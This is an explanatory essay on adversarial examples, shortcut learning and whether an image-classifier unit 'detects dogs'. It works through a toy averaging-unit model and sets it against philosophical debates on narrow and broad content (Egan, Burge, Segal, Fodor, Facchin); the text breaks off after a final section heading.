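# Adversarial Examples, Shortcut Learning and What a Neural Network Unit Detects

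## What it means to say a unit detects dogs, and two ways the claim can fail

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a category, such as "dog" or "bicycle". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the category through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Training gradually adjusts the numbers used in these steps, called weights, until the network's answers mostly match the labels on a large collection of pictures. Nobody writes down a rule for recognising dogs, so researchers have to work out what rule the trained network follows.

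In mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of trained networks, researchers describe single components as detecting things in the outside world, such as curves, car wheels or dogs. Two well-documented failures of classifiers cast doubt on these descriptions. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network's output changes, although people see no relevant difference. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails where the intended rule would succeed. Either can leave a "dog" component active when no dog is present, or inactive when one is obvious, which suggests that the component was always responding to something more specific and less familiar. Researchers and philosophers disagree about how to describe the component in that case. One proposal is to state only the function it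 computes, without mentioning the outside world.

### A classifier and its units as functions

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels high and 224 wide has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, so its list has 150,528 entries. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which named adversarial examples, treats a classifier as a function f that maps each such list to one of k categories. The last layer of the network computes a score for every category, and the network picks the category with the highest score.

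The network has layers of neurons between the pixels and the scores. A neuron multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight and adds up the results. In many networks, it then replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Because each layer is computed from the one below, down to the pixels, a neuron's activation is a function of the picture, computed as part of f. This mapping from input values to activation is the neuron's intrinsic function. The weights and the architecture (the plan of which neurons feed which) determine it completely, so anyone with a copy of the network could work out the activation for any list of input values without knowing what a dog is or where the pictures came from.

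Single neurons are not always the best components to study. In *Zoom In*, an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found no subtle property that the three share. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. Many researchers therefore study directions. A direction is a fixed set of weights over all the neurons in a layer, and applying it to the layer's activations gives one number, like the activation of a single neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a field-wide shift from neurons towards such alternatives. A unit is one thing with one activation value, so both neurons and directions can count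 as units.

Researchers use the word "feature" in two senses, which causes confusion. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current uses, for neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary of directions and nodes of a circuit, which are all parts of the network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers also use the word for properties of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a forum post by a philosopher, notes both uses in Olah and colleagues' essay, where features are sometimes parts that weights join together and sometimes things about dogs that neurons detect. Philosophers call the internal state that carries information the vehicle, and what the state stands for its content. A unit is a vehicle, and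 whether its content is dogs is a separate question. Williams and colleagues ask what could make a state represent cats rather than dogs, or rather than cat-shaped things.

### How a unit gets the label "dog"

A distal label describes a unit by an object or property in the outside world, such as "dog". The simplest way to find one is to run a large set of pictures through the network and look at those that activate the unit most. If they all show dogs, "dog" is the obvious label. This practice is still common. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, displays the patches and images that most strongly activate units in three newer networks. Labels can also be quite specific. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes one unit as a detector of dogs with fluffy white fur.

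The pictures that activate a unit most strongly are rarely enough to single out one label. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) took neuron 4b:409 of InceptionV1, a candidate dog-head detector, and asked how anyone could know that it was not a detector of snouts, or of a fur texture that occurs only on heads. People may also see patterns that aren't there. The lecture notes *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* describe an experiment in which people found a common theme even in random lists of words, and raise the question of how much meaning they would find in a random handful of pictures.

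Olah's reply for 4b:409 was feature visualisation, which adjusts an artificial picture step by step to raise the unit's activation. The resulting picture combined snout, eyes and fur in roughly the arrangement of a head, which is evidence against labelling the unit a snout detector or a fur-texture detector. Everything in such a picture is there because it raised the activation, so the method gives causal evidence, whereas a list of the pictures that activate the unit most gives only a correlation.

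A second method is to compare the unit with labelled data instead of relying on an observer's impression. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled pictures with annotations that mark, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of more than a thousand concepts appears. Each unit they studied has an activation at every location in a picture. For each unit, they found the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of locations, marked the regions above that level, and compared them with the regions annotated as, say, "dog". The score is the area where the two sets of regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. A unit counts as a detector of a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit is named after the one with the highest score.

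A perfect match would score 1, so 0.04 is a lenient standard. A unit can pass even when up to 96% of the combined area lies outside the overlap. Even so, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that only a small fraction of units pass in ResNet, the network with the best results, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Bau and colleagues also tested the labels with human raters, using only units that people could interpret in the last such layer of one network. After seeing the top regions for these units, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that people had written. The results also depend on which concepts are on the list. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* mentions a unit whose closest match in such a comparison is "cat" but which appears to detect whiskers pointing left.

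These two routes have produced conflicting evidence about which units deserve labels. Szegedy and colleagues inspected the top pictures for random directions and found them as meaningful as the top pictures for neurons. Bau and colleagues put a layer of 256 neurons through a random rotation, which mixes the neurons but loses no information, and found 80% fewer distinct concepts with a matching unit. Bau and colleagues' result deserves more weight because it uses a fixed score rather than a visual impression, although the score covers only concepts on the annotators' list.

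The third route follows the unit forward to the output it feeds. If a unit strongly raises the score for "dog", there is some reason to call it a dog detector, because the people who made the training set attached the word "dog" to that score. Researchers can test the connection by interfering with it. Olah reports that after his team removed a unit for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* objects that the other two routes don't show whether the unit plays the role of the concept in the network's processing.

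Olah and colleagues give less evidence for their dog-head unit than for their curve detectors. For curve detectors they offer seven lines of evidence, including responses to artificial curves at controlled angles, the weights that build the unit, and a replacement unit whose weights they set by hand. For the dog-head unit they rely mainly on feature visualisation and the pictures that activate it most, and they say that some of the other methods take a lot of effort for such high-level units.

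Most of this evidence comes from pictures drawn from the training distribution (the population of labelled inputs behind the training data) or from one much like it. Szegedy and colleagues noted that inspecting a network this way explains what it does on only one part of its input domain. Olah and colleagues remark that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". The two would behave almost identically on ordinary photographs, so telling them apart requires unusual inputs. Adversarial examples and shortcuts both provide some.

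### Adversarial examples

Suppose a classifier f gives a picture x its correct label y. An altered picture x + δ is an adversarial example for f if f(x + δ) ≠ y and δ belongs to a set Δ of permitted changes. The set Δ usually consists of all changes whose size is at most some small bound ε. If size means the largest change to any single input value, no value may change by more than ε. Szegedy and colleagues used a variant in which they fixed a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would make the classifier return it.

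Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed each input value of a panda photograph by 0.007, which for the network GoogLeNet corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. People could see no change, but the network now labelled the panda a gibbon, as the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) recounts in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*.

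Goodfellow and colleagues explain why tiny changes to the inputs can greatly change a unit's activation. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the average magnitude of the weights is m. Changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the activation by ε × m × n, which grows with n even if ε stays small. With 150,528 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the activation rises by about 10.5. Random noise has a much smaller effect because the changes it makes to the sum mostly cancel. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% of images correctly when noise made the digits hardly readable, but it classified none correctly after carefully chosen changes with about a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation.

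The formula assumes that y is the correct label for x + δ as well as for x, and the bound ε stands in for the judgement that the altered picture still shows a panda. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, say that the right choice of Δ depends on the domain. The American standards agency NIST (2025) defines adversarial examples by their similarity to the original sample and an altered prediction, and does not specify how to measure similarity. The network's weights alone therefore determine that the output changed, but whether the new output is a mistake depends on facts about pandas or the people who look at them.

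### Shortcuts

An adversarial example is a particular input that somebody has to search for, whereas a shortcut is a rule the network follows, which ordinary photographs can expose. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a classifier that was deliberately trained to learn a shortcut. The researchers used 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow, or a light area at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. Because the training photographs were chosen to produce this result, the experiment doesn't show how often shortcuts arise in practice. But a researcher who looked only at photographs chosen in the same way would have had good reason to describe the value that decides the classifier's answer as a wolf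 detector.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that succeeds on a standard test set but fails on out-of-distribution data, meaning data from a population that differs from the training distribution. A standard test set measures only whether a rule succeeds on new data from the training distribution. Of the rules that fit the training data, only some pass this test, and fewer still also succeed out of distribution.

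A toy data set from Geirhos and colleagues shows why training cannot rule out shortcuts. Stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the picture, moons always appear at the top left or bottom right, and the stars are larger. A network can therefore pass the standard test by using shape, location or the number of white pixels, and nothing in the training data favours shape. The network they trained learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer predicted category. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended rule depends on the observer, so the definition of a shortcut, like that of an adversarial example, refers to something outside the network.

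### A unit that averages 10,000 weak cues

Tsipras and colleagues give an example simple enough to calculate by hand. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their labels are abstract, but here +1 means "dog" and −1 means "no dog". Each input is a list of 10,001 numbers. The first, the strong cue, is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. The other 10,000, the weak values, are each drawn at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +0.03 when there is a dog and −0.03 when there is none.

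One weak value is nearly worthless as evidence, since its sign agrees with the label only about 51.2% of the time. Averaging rescues it. Consider a unit that ignores the strong cue and computes

a(x) = (x₂ + x₃ + … + x₁₀₀₀₁) / 10,000,

and read a positive activation as "dog". The average of 10,000 independent draws keeps the mean of 0.03, but its standard deviation shrinks to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. With a dog present, the activation therefore centres on a point three standard deviations above zero, and it falls below zero only 0.13% of the time. The unit is right 99.87% of the time and comfortably beats the strong cue. All three routes to a label lead to "dog": the inputs that activate the unit most are nearly all dogs, the unit agrees with the labelled data almost perfectly, and a network that has to recognise dogs would do well to feed it into the "dog" score.

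If an attacker shifts every weak value by 0.06 against the label, the mean of each weak value when there is a dog drops from +0.03 to −0.03. The average is then centred three of its standard deviations below zero, and the unit is right 0.13% of the time. The shift is only 0.06 standard deviations for a single weak value but six for the average, so the pooling that made the unit accurate also makes it fragile. Researchers call this kind of pattern a non-robust feature. The same attack only reduces a strong cue of +1 to 0.94, so its sign doesn't change and a rule that follows the strong cue stays 95% accurate.

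Tsipras and colleagues prove that better training cannot remove this weakness without lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs. On this data, any classifier with an error rate of e on ordinary inputs can be right at most 19e of the time against such an attack, so one that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can reach at most 19% on the worst-case ones. Training that rewards only accuracy on ordinary inputs will therefore favour the averaging unit. Real pictures do not consist of 10,000 independent cues, but Tsipras and colleagues saw qualitatively similar behaviour in linear classifiers of handwritten digits, which gave weight even to features only weakly correlated with the label.

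### The same unit in a second world

Philosophers who debate the nature of thought have a test for whether a description depends on a thing's surroundings. They imagine an exact duplicate somewhere else and ask whether the description still applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* calls the content of a mental state narrow if the individual's intrinsic properties completely determine it. Intrinsic properties are those that don't depend on the environment, such as a penny's shape but not its being in somebody's pocket. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes is a different chemical, XYZ, that seems the same as water. Oscar lives on Earth in 1750, before anyone knows what water consists of, and his duplicate lives on the other planet. Putnam argued that Oscar's word "water" refers to water and his duplicate's refers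 to XYZ, although the two men match in every intrinsic respect. If he is right, what the word refers to is not narrow, and philosophers call it broad, or wide. Some philosophers reject Putnam's conclusion, but the test doesn't depend on it.

The same test applies to the averaging unit. Suppose there is a second world, besides the one Tsipras and colleagues describe, where the 10,000 weak values correlate with grass instead of dogs. Their mean is +0.03 when there is grass and −0.03 when there is none. Grass is present half the time, dogs are no more common on grass than elsewhere, and the strong cue still correlates with dogs. If an exact copy of the network is used in this world, its unit computes the same average, so the two units have the same activation for any given list of 10,001 numbers. But in the second world, a high activation is good evidence of grass and no longer evidence of a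 dog.

| Situation | Averaging unit is right | Strong cue is right |
|---|---|---|
| First world, about dogs | 99.87% | 95% |
| First world, about dogs, weak values shifted by 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% |
| Second world, about dogs | 50% | 95% |
| Second world, about grass | 99.87% | 50% |

A researcher in the second world who looked at the pictures that activate the unit most, or compared the unit with labelled regions, would label it "grass". An intrinsic description, such as "computes the average of inputs 2 to 10,001", would be equally true of an identical network in any environment. "Detects dogs" and "detects grass" are relational descriptions. They depend on the environment, the training data or the history of the network, so they can differ between two identical copies.

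What a unit detects can also depend on whether we go by its training history or its present surroundings. The copy in the second world may have been trained there on grass labels, or it may have been trained on dogs in the first world and then moved. If it was moved, someone who goes by training history will still call it a dog unit, now wrong half the time, while someone who goes by present surroundings will call it a grass unit that is nearly always right. The intrinsic function is the same in both cases, so it does not determine whether the unit detects dogs or grass.

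### Two meanings of "narrow"

In everyday speech, a narrower label names something more specific, as "fur texture" does compared with "dog", or "whiskers pointing left" compared with "cat". Such a label is still relational, because whether it is true depends on the world around the network as well as on the unit's function. In a world without fur, where carpets happened to produce the same pixel values, a copy of the network would contain a unit with exactly the same function, but the label "fur texture" would be false of it.

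In the philosophers' sense, a description is narrow if it doesn't depend on the environment, however many inputs it covers. "Active when the weak values add up to more than zero" is narrow in this sense, but it covers half of all possible inputs, most of them static that resembles no real object. A fine-grained label also doesn't have to apply to fewer things than the label it replaces, since fur occurs on cats and coats as well as on dogs.

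Even if adversarial examples show that a "dog" unit responds to something narrower than dogs, it doesn't follow that the unit's content is narrow in the philosophers' sense, which would mean describing it by its function and leaving the environment out. An argument can shift between these two senses of "narrow" without anyone noticing. Someone who accepts that the unit responds to something narrower than dogs can replace "dog" with a more specific label and still describe the unit by what it responds to in the world.

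The question is whether adversarial examples and shortcuts favour intrinsic descriptions of a unit over relational ones, both for explaining what it does and for predicting what it will do out of distribution. One answer is that they do, so we should describe the unit only by its function. Another keeps the label "dog" and treats the unit's reversal under the 0.06 shift as an error about dogs. A third relabels the unit with a different property of the world, such as the faint pattern that runs through the weak values whenever a dog is present. Someone who knows the function can calculate the effect of the shift exactly, while the label "dog" gives no reason to expect it. But to predict whether the unit will be active in front of a lawn, that person must first find out what numbers a lawn produces, and the answer differs between the two worlds.

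## The case for describing a unit by the function it computes

A researcher can calculate the averaging unit's collapse from its function but not from the label "dog", so it is tempting to conclude that the function is the better description. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. An explanation of what a unit does must hold in the cases it explains.
2. The label "dog" does not hold off the training distribution, where the unit can be active without a dog and inactive in front of one.
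3. The intrinsic function holds for every input, on the training distribution or off it.

Therefore, explanations and predictions of what the unit does off the training distribution should use the function and not the label.

The argument in this form is a reconstruction, and only parts of it have defenders in print. The philosopher Frances Egan has defended the claim that the function holds in every environment, though she writes about theories of human vision and movement rather than image classifiers. The claim that the label fails rests on experiments such as those of Szegedy and colleagues. The reconstruction adds the requirement that an explanation hold in every case it explains, and it adds the use of adversarial examples to reach the conclusion. Egan defends the weaker claim that a more general description is better if other things are equal.

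The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the premises. A fine-grained label might also hold in the troublesome cases, and then the function would not be the only description that does. A description can also be true of a case without explaining it. And some people will deny that the label fails, because a dog detector can make mistakes and still be a dog detector.

### Egan's account of computational theories

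Egan's main example is David Marr's theory of vision, published in 1982. In its first stage, the eye smooths the image and then measures how much the brightness at each point differs from that of its surroundings. Mathematicians call this function the Laplacian of a Gaussian. Matthen's reply to Egan, *Representationalism Defended*, describes a retinal cell that computes roughly this function. Light at the centre of its field makes it fire faster, and light in the ring around the centre makes it fire more slowly. In uniform light or darkness the two effects cancel, so the cell fires at its resting rate unless a boundary between light and dark crosses its field.

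Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, puts the mathematical description of such a cell ahead of the common description of it as an edge detector, because the mechanism would compute the same function on a planet where light behaved differently, or inside an ear. On her account, a device computes a function if one mapping sorts its physical states into types and another pairs those types with numbers, so that the state paired with an input always leads to the state paired with the correct output. Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, concludes that two physically identical systems compute the same functions, because any mapping that fits one fits the other.

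Computing this function helps an animal see only in some environments. In ours, sharp changes of brightness that appear at several scales at once usually mark a physical boundary, such as the edge of an object. Egan counts such facts as part of the theory, along with the function. She excludes "the cell represents edges", which she calls an "intentional gloss", a commentary that theorists add to connect the mathematics with the ability they want to explain. Describing a response as an error is also part of the gloss. If the mechanism responds to a shadow in poor light, it still computes the same function, and we call the result a mistake because we wanted to know how the animal finds edges.

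For the averaging unit, the function is the average, the fact about the first world is that the weak values tend to be slightly high when there is a dog, and the commentary is "detects dogs". In the second world, only the fact and the commentary change. In the previous section's calculation, the function alone was enough to show that the attack lowers the activation by 0.06. The figure of 0.13% also required the average of the weak values when a dog is present, which is a fact about the first world.

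Egan's *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) argues that the description of a mechanism should leave out the environment, because classifications that use fewer facts about surroundings support generalisations that cover more cases. In an example she adapts from the philosopher Martin Davies, a component of one creature's visual system calculates depth from the small differences between the two eyes' images, and a physically identical component of another creature's auditory system calculates a property of sounds. If a surgeon swapped them, neither creature would notice. A theory that sorted the components into "visual" and "auditory" would miss what they share. Egan thinks theorists should describe the component and its surroundings separately and then combine the two, as physicists do with a falling leaf and the wind. This also lets them work out what would happen in different surroundings,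 which is what someone who moves a classifier to unfamiliar data wants to know.

Egan rejects a stronger argument for the same conclusion. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that science always classifies things by their causal powers, which twins share. He imagined calling every particle an "H-particle" while a certain coin lay heads up and a "T-particle" while it lay tails up. Physicists would rightly ignore the distinction, since turning the coin over doesn't change what any particle can do. But Egan points out in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* (1991) that geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by their origin, and that biologists would count a newly evolved animal exactly like a pterodactyl as a new species. She also describes two identical answering machines. One, sold to single people, plays "I love you", and the other, sold to the Isle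 of View Hotel, plays "Isle of View". The messages sound the same but mean different things. Egan concludes that the right classification depends on the goal. It will probably leave out the environment if the goal is to characterise a mechanism, and will probably include it if the goal is to explain behaviour in a particular setting.

A description of a mechanism doesn't always improve when it leaves out more of the surroundings. Wilson (1994), in *Wide Computationalism*, objects that Egan's argument about duplicates assumes that a computing system ends where the individual ends. Someone who multiplies long numbers on paper stores the intermediate results outside the head, so the system that multiplies arguably includes the paper. Researchers who study a classifier also have to decide where to draw the boundary. If they take the layer below as a unit's input, its function is one weighted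 sum, which would stay the same if they transplanted the unit into another network. But that sum doesn't describe how the unit responds to pictures until they add the layers underneath. If they include the camera, the function runs from the light in a scene to the activation, and a new lens changes it. Starting at the pixels is a sensible compromise, because an attacker changes the pixels.

### Cracks, shadows and the content that twins share

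The main opponent of this view is the philosopher Tyler Burge, who argued in *Individualism and Psychology* (1986) that Marr's own theory classifies visual states by what normally causes them. In his example, a person often sees thin shadows on a surface and correctly sees them as shadows, but occasionally mistakes a crack of the same size and shape for a shadow. A physical duplicate of this person lives in a world where such shadows never occur and only cracks cause this visual state. Burge holds that the duplicate correctly sees cracks as cracks. The same internal state therefore represents shadows in one person and cracks in the other. If the theory of vision classifies states by what they represent, two physically identical people can be in different visual states.

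Gabriel Segal replied in *Seeing What Is Not There* (1989) that the twins share one content, which covers both thin dark shadows and thin dark cracks. Segal argued that nothing in the visual system distinguishes shadows from cracks, so there is no reason to credit either twin with the more specific content. On this view, the twin looking at the crack makes no visual mistake. Segal regards the shared content as narrow in the philosophers' sense because the twins have it in common, even though it covers more than "shadow" does.

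Egan disagrees with both Burge and Segal. In 1991 she replied to Burge that his argument fails at its first step, because the descriptions in terms of shadows and edges belong to Marr's explanation of the theory and not to the theory itself. If someone whose eyes work as Marr described moved to a world where the same states had different causes, she said, Marr's theory would still be true of that person. Against Segal, she argued that a content shared by twins in every possible environment would have to list everything that might normally cause the state in any of those environments. Such a list would be "wildly disjunctive" and would explain no more than a pattern in the image could.

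In 2014 Egan made the same point with a story about a textbook. A visual mechanism on Earth tracks edges. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism tracks shadows. A publisher wants one edition for both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that includes edges and shadows. Sales on Earth collapse because readers now need an appendix explaining how the mechanism helps anyone see where things are. "Edgedow" still isn't narrow content, because the mechanism might track something else on a third planet, so the label depends on which two planets the publisher had in mind.

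### What a more general label does to error

Segal's approach is easy to try on the averaging unit. The label "dog" failed when an attacker shifted the weak values, so perhaps the unit detects "dog or weak shift". The table shows how often the unit's activity matches each description in the first world.

| Description of when the unit is active | Unaltered inputs | No dog, weak values raised by 0.06 | Dog, weak values lowered by 0.06 |
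|---|---|---|---|
| There is a dog | 99.87% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| There is a dog, or someone has raised the weak values | 99.87% | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| There is a dog and nobody has lowered the weak values, or someone has raised them | 99.87% | 99.87% | 99.87% |
| The average of the weak values is above zero | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding "or weak shift" to the label fixes only one of the two kinds of error. The unit's activity with no dog present now counts as correct, but its silence in front of a dog is still an error, so the label also needs an exception. Each such change turns an apparent mistake into a success. We could also count the remaining 0.13% as correct by adding "or the weak values were high by chance". The label would then mean only that something made the average positive, and the unit could no longer misrepresent anything. This is a serious problem for a description that was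 supposed to be about the world, because many philosophers expect any account of representation to allow for misrepresentation.

Even the repaired labels don't carry over from one world to another. In the second world, where the weak values follow grass, "dog or grass" matches the unit's activity only about 75% of the time if dogs and grass each appear in half of the pictures. The mismatches occur because the unit is inactive for dogs that are not on grass. As with Egan's appendix, a more accurate label would have to specify the world, such as "a dog in the first world and grass in the second".

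### Fodor's mapping from contexts to contents

Fodor, following Stephen White, proposed a kind of narrow content that allows for error. He defined it as a function that takes a context and returns a broad content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the context must include where the thinker acquired the concept. If Oscar moved to the planet of XYZ, his thoughts would still be about water, at least at first, so he would mistake the local liquid for water.

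For the averaging unit, the mapping returns "dog" for the copy trained in the first world and "grass" for the copy trained in the second. It also returns "dog" for a copy trained among dogs and then moved to the second world, so that copy is wrong half the time. The mapping is narrow because all three copies share it, and in each context it supplies a label that the unit can get wrong.

The mapping from where a unit was trained to its label adds little to the case against the label. An attacker who shifts the weak values doesn't change where the unit was trained, so the mapping still returns "dog", and that label still fails under the attack. The mapping is also easy to confuse with the intrinsic function, which takes a list of numbers and returns an activation. Nobody can work out the mapping from the weights without a theory of what makes a unit's content dogs and not grass. The Stanford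 Encyclopedia reports Fodor's worry that narrow content seems impossible to put into words. A rough description of this unit's content would be "whatever raised the weak values where the unit was trained", but that phrase only describes how to find a label. By 1995 Fodor had given up the idea that narrow content is important for psychology.

### A function that only restates the network

If knowing a unit's function only means being able to run the network, the description predicts all of the unit's outputs but may not explain them, just as a complete list of a country's weather readings would not explain its climate. Having all the weights also did not let researchers foresee the first adversarial examples.

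Egan partly answers this objection by requiring that the function belong to a class that mathematicians already understand. In one of her examples, Shadmehr and Wise's theory of reaching, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. Egan says the theory is illuminating because a sailor who knows the distance and direction from port to the ship, and from port to buried treasure, can find the course to the treasure by the same subtraction. Describing a mechanism as vector subtraction lets people apply what they already know about vector subtraction to it.

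Knowing that the averaging unit computes an average lets us predict how it responds to changes in its inputs without running the network. Reordering the inputs has no effect. Adding 1 to half of the weak values and subtracting 1 from the other half also leaves the activation unchanged, even though this alters the input drastically. An attacker who can change only one value must change it by about 300 to bring a typical activation down to zero. Lowering half of the values by just 0.06 lowers the average by 0.03, which reduces the unit's accuracy to chance.

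A unit deep in an image classifier has no such convenient name. Its formula includes the computations of every layer below it, and writing it out doesn't help people understand the whole. They need an intermediate description that mentions only input values but is much shorter than the full formula.

One way to describe a unit is by the weight it gives each pixel. In a network built only from weighted sums and the rule that replaces negative totals with zero, a unit's activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, plus a constant, as long as the same neurons stay above zero. Near any given picture, the pixel weights and that constant describe the unit exactly, and an attacker can use the weights to choose which way to push each pixel. This description explains a single adversarial example very well, but the weights will usually be different for a picture that puts other neurons above zero.

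The other candidate is a description of patterns in the image. Marr used such descriptions for structures that matched no convenient property of the scene, saying that they represented discontinuities in the image rather than the edges of objects. Egan notes that such contents are narrow, and that Marr used them as a last resort. A researcher could likewise describe a unit labelled "fur texture" as active when the pixel values form fine, roughly parallel stripes a few pixels apart. That description would be equally true of a copy of the unit in a world with carpets and no fur. It would also cover far more pictures than a list of pixel weights that is exact only near one of them.

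Descriptions of this kind are approximate, so they can end up depending on the environment. Suppose that the stripes account for the unit's activity in 95% of photographs. That figure applies to a particular population of pictures, and it could be quite different for another population or for pictures that someone has altered on purpose. To stay intrinsic, the description would have to give its range as a condition on pixel values, such as "whenever neighbouring pixels differ by less than 0.1". Few labelled units come with such a condition. The strongest candidates are the curve detectors of Olah and colleagues, who needed a rule that a person could state in order to set the weights of a replacement unit by hand.

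### Facchin's counterexample

In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin uses adversarial examples to argue against Egan. He says her view requires a systematic relation between what a device computes and how it succeeds or fails. For example, when a person reaches for a cup and overshoots, a theorist can say that the brain calculated too large a difference between hand and cup, and the larger the miscalculation, the worse the overshoot. Facchin finds no such relation for adversarial examples and gives three reasons.

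The researchers whom adversarial examples surprised knew only what kind of function a deep classifier computes, one that takes a list of input values and gives a probability for each label. Facchin takes their surprise to show that knowing the function was not enough for prediction, but they did not know the particular function. The averaging unit and a unit that copies the strong cue both turn a list of 10,001 numbers into one number, yet the attack ruins the first unit's accuracy and leaves the second 95% accurate. The particular function each unit computes is enough to predict this difference, although the kind of function they share is not.

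This reply is sound but limited. Researchers did have the particular function in one sense, since they had the weights, but they lacked a form of it that they could reason about. Egan requires such a form, and it is still missing for most units in large classifiers. Facchin's point about surprise therefore doesn't refute the principle, but it does weaken the claim that functions already provide explanations.

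He next points out that an adversarial example made for one network often fools others with different parameters, and in the same way. He argues that if networks with different mathematics make identical errors, the mathematics can't explain the errors. But networks with different parameters can compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. Units that compute different functions can also share errors. A second unit that averages only the first 5,000 weak values gives every weak value a different weight from the original unit, and it is right 98.3% of the time on ordinary inputs. If an attacker lowers all 10,000 values by 0.06 to fool the original unit about a dog, the second unit is right only 1.7% of the time. A third unit, which averages the other 5,000 values, would be unaffected by an attack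 that changes only the values the second unit uses. Whether an error carries over depends on which inputs the units share, and anyone who has the functions can calculate it. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for real networks in 2014, suggesting that networks trained on the same task learn similar functions.

In the toy case, separately trained networks come to rely on the same inputs because the weak values correlate with dogs in the training data. The function does not contain that fact, but Egan can allow for it, since she counts facts about the environment as part of the theory. Facchin doubts this reply because errors carry over even between networks with different training sets. In the experiment he cites, though, Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of one collection of handwritten digits. The halves had no image in common, but they came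 from the same population, so whatever patterns correlated with each digit in one half would have correlated with it in the other.

Facchin's remaining argument is that the available explanations mention things in the world. He cites Ilyas and colleagues, who in 2019 attributed the errors to non-robust features, and Zhou and Firestone, who found in the same year that people can often guess which label a machine will give an altered picture. The explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues is a counterexample to the general claim, because it describes how many small changes to a weighted sum add up, without mentioning any objects. But it explains only why the activation changes so much. Calling the result a mistake requires mentioning the panda in the picture. The definition of a non-robust feature also refers to the correct label.

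Matthen's reply to Egan suggests that function and content answer different questions. Biologists who study migration ask both how birds find their way and why they migrate, and the two answers don't compete. For Matthen, the function explains how a visual system picks out spheres, and the content "sphere" explains why it computes that function. He adds that content explains what people do next, as when they cup their hands to pick up something that looks like a sphere. This second point is harder to apply to a classifier, which only raises one score in a list, and people attach the word "dog" to that score.

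Facchin's examples would be stronger evidence against Egan if the networks had nothing in common but their errors. A clear counterexample would be two networks that rely on quite different patterns of pixel values near a given picture, yet give the same wrong answer when someone alters it. Having different parameters or architectures isn't enough, because such networks can still compute nearly the same function.

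## The case for keeping the dog label and calling the failures errors

Suppose someone alters a photograph of a cat until a classifier's "dog" unit becomes active. Nothing in the unit's intrinsic function makes this activation wrong, but most people would still call it a mistake. Calling it a mistake requires a standard, and one way to supply one is to keep the distal label. On this view, the unit stands for dogs, so it misrepresents the cat as a dog, just as Burge's observer misrepresents a crack as a shadow.

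In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine StopSignDetector, a network whose light blinks at photographs of stop signs. If a slight alteration to one of these photographs keeps the light off, the network has misclassified the picture only if the label "stop sign detector" was correct. Otherwise, the alteration has revealed that the network was detecting some complicated structural property S, which most of the stop signs in the training set had and most of the other pictures lacked. Cappelen and Dever doubt that training gives anyone a reason to expect S and stop signs to coincide in new pictures. They note that two networks trained on the same data can classify new cases slightly differently, which suggests that each detects a different property.

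The main advantage of keeping the dog label is that it makes sense of the phrase "adversarial error". Egan could reply that the standard of correctness belongs to the commentary that people add to the mathematics. A speaker in the online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* concedes that we can call a classifier wrong for taking a raccoon for a cat only because we already think it should pick out real cats. If people supply the whole standard, an engineer can mark the network's answers right or wrong and still describe every unit by the mathematical function it computes. Labelling the unit itself "dog" requires a standard that comes from the unit or its history.

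### Why correlation is not enough

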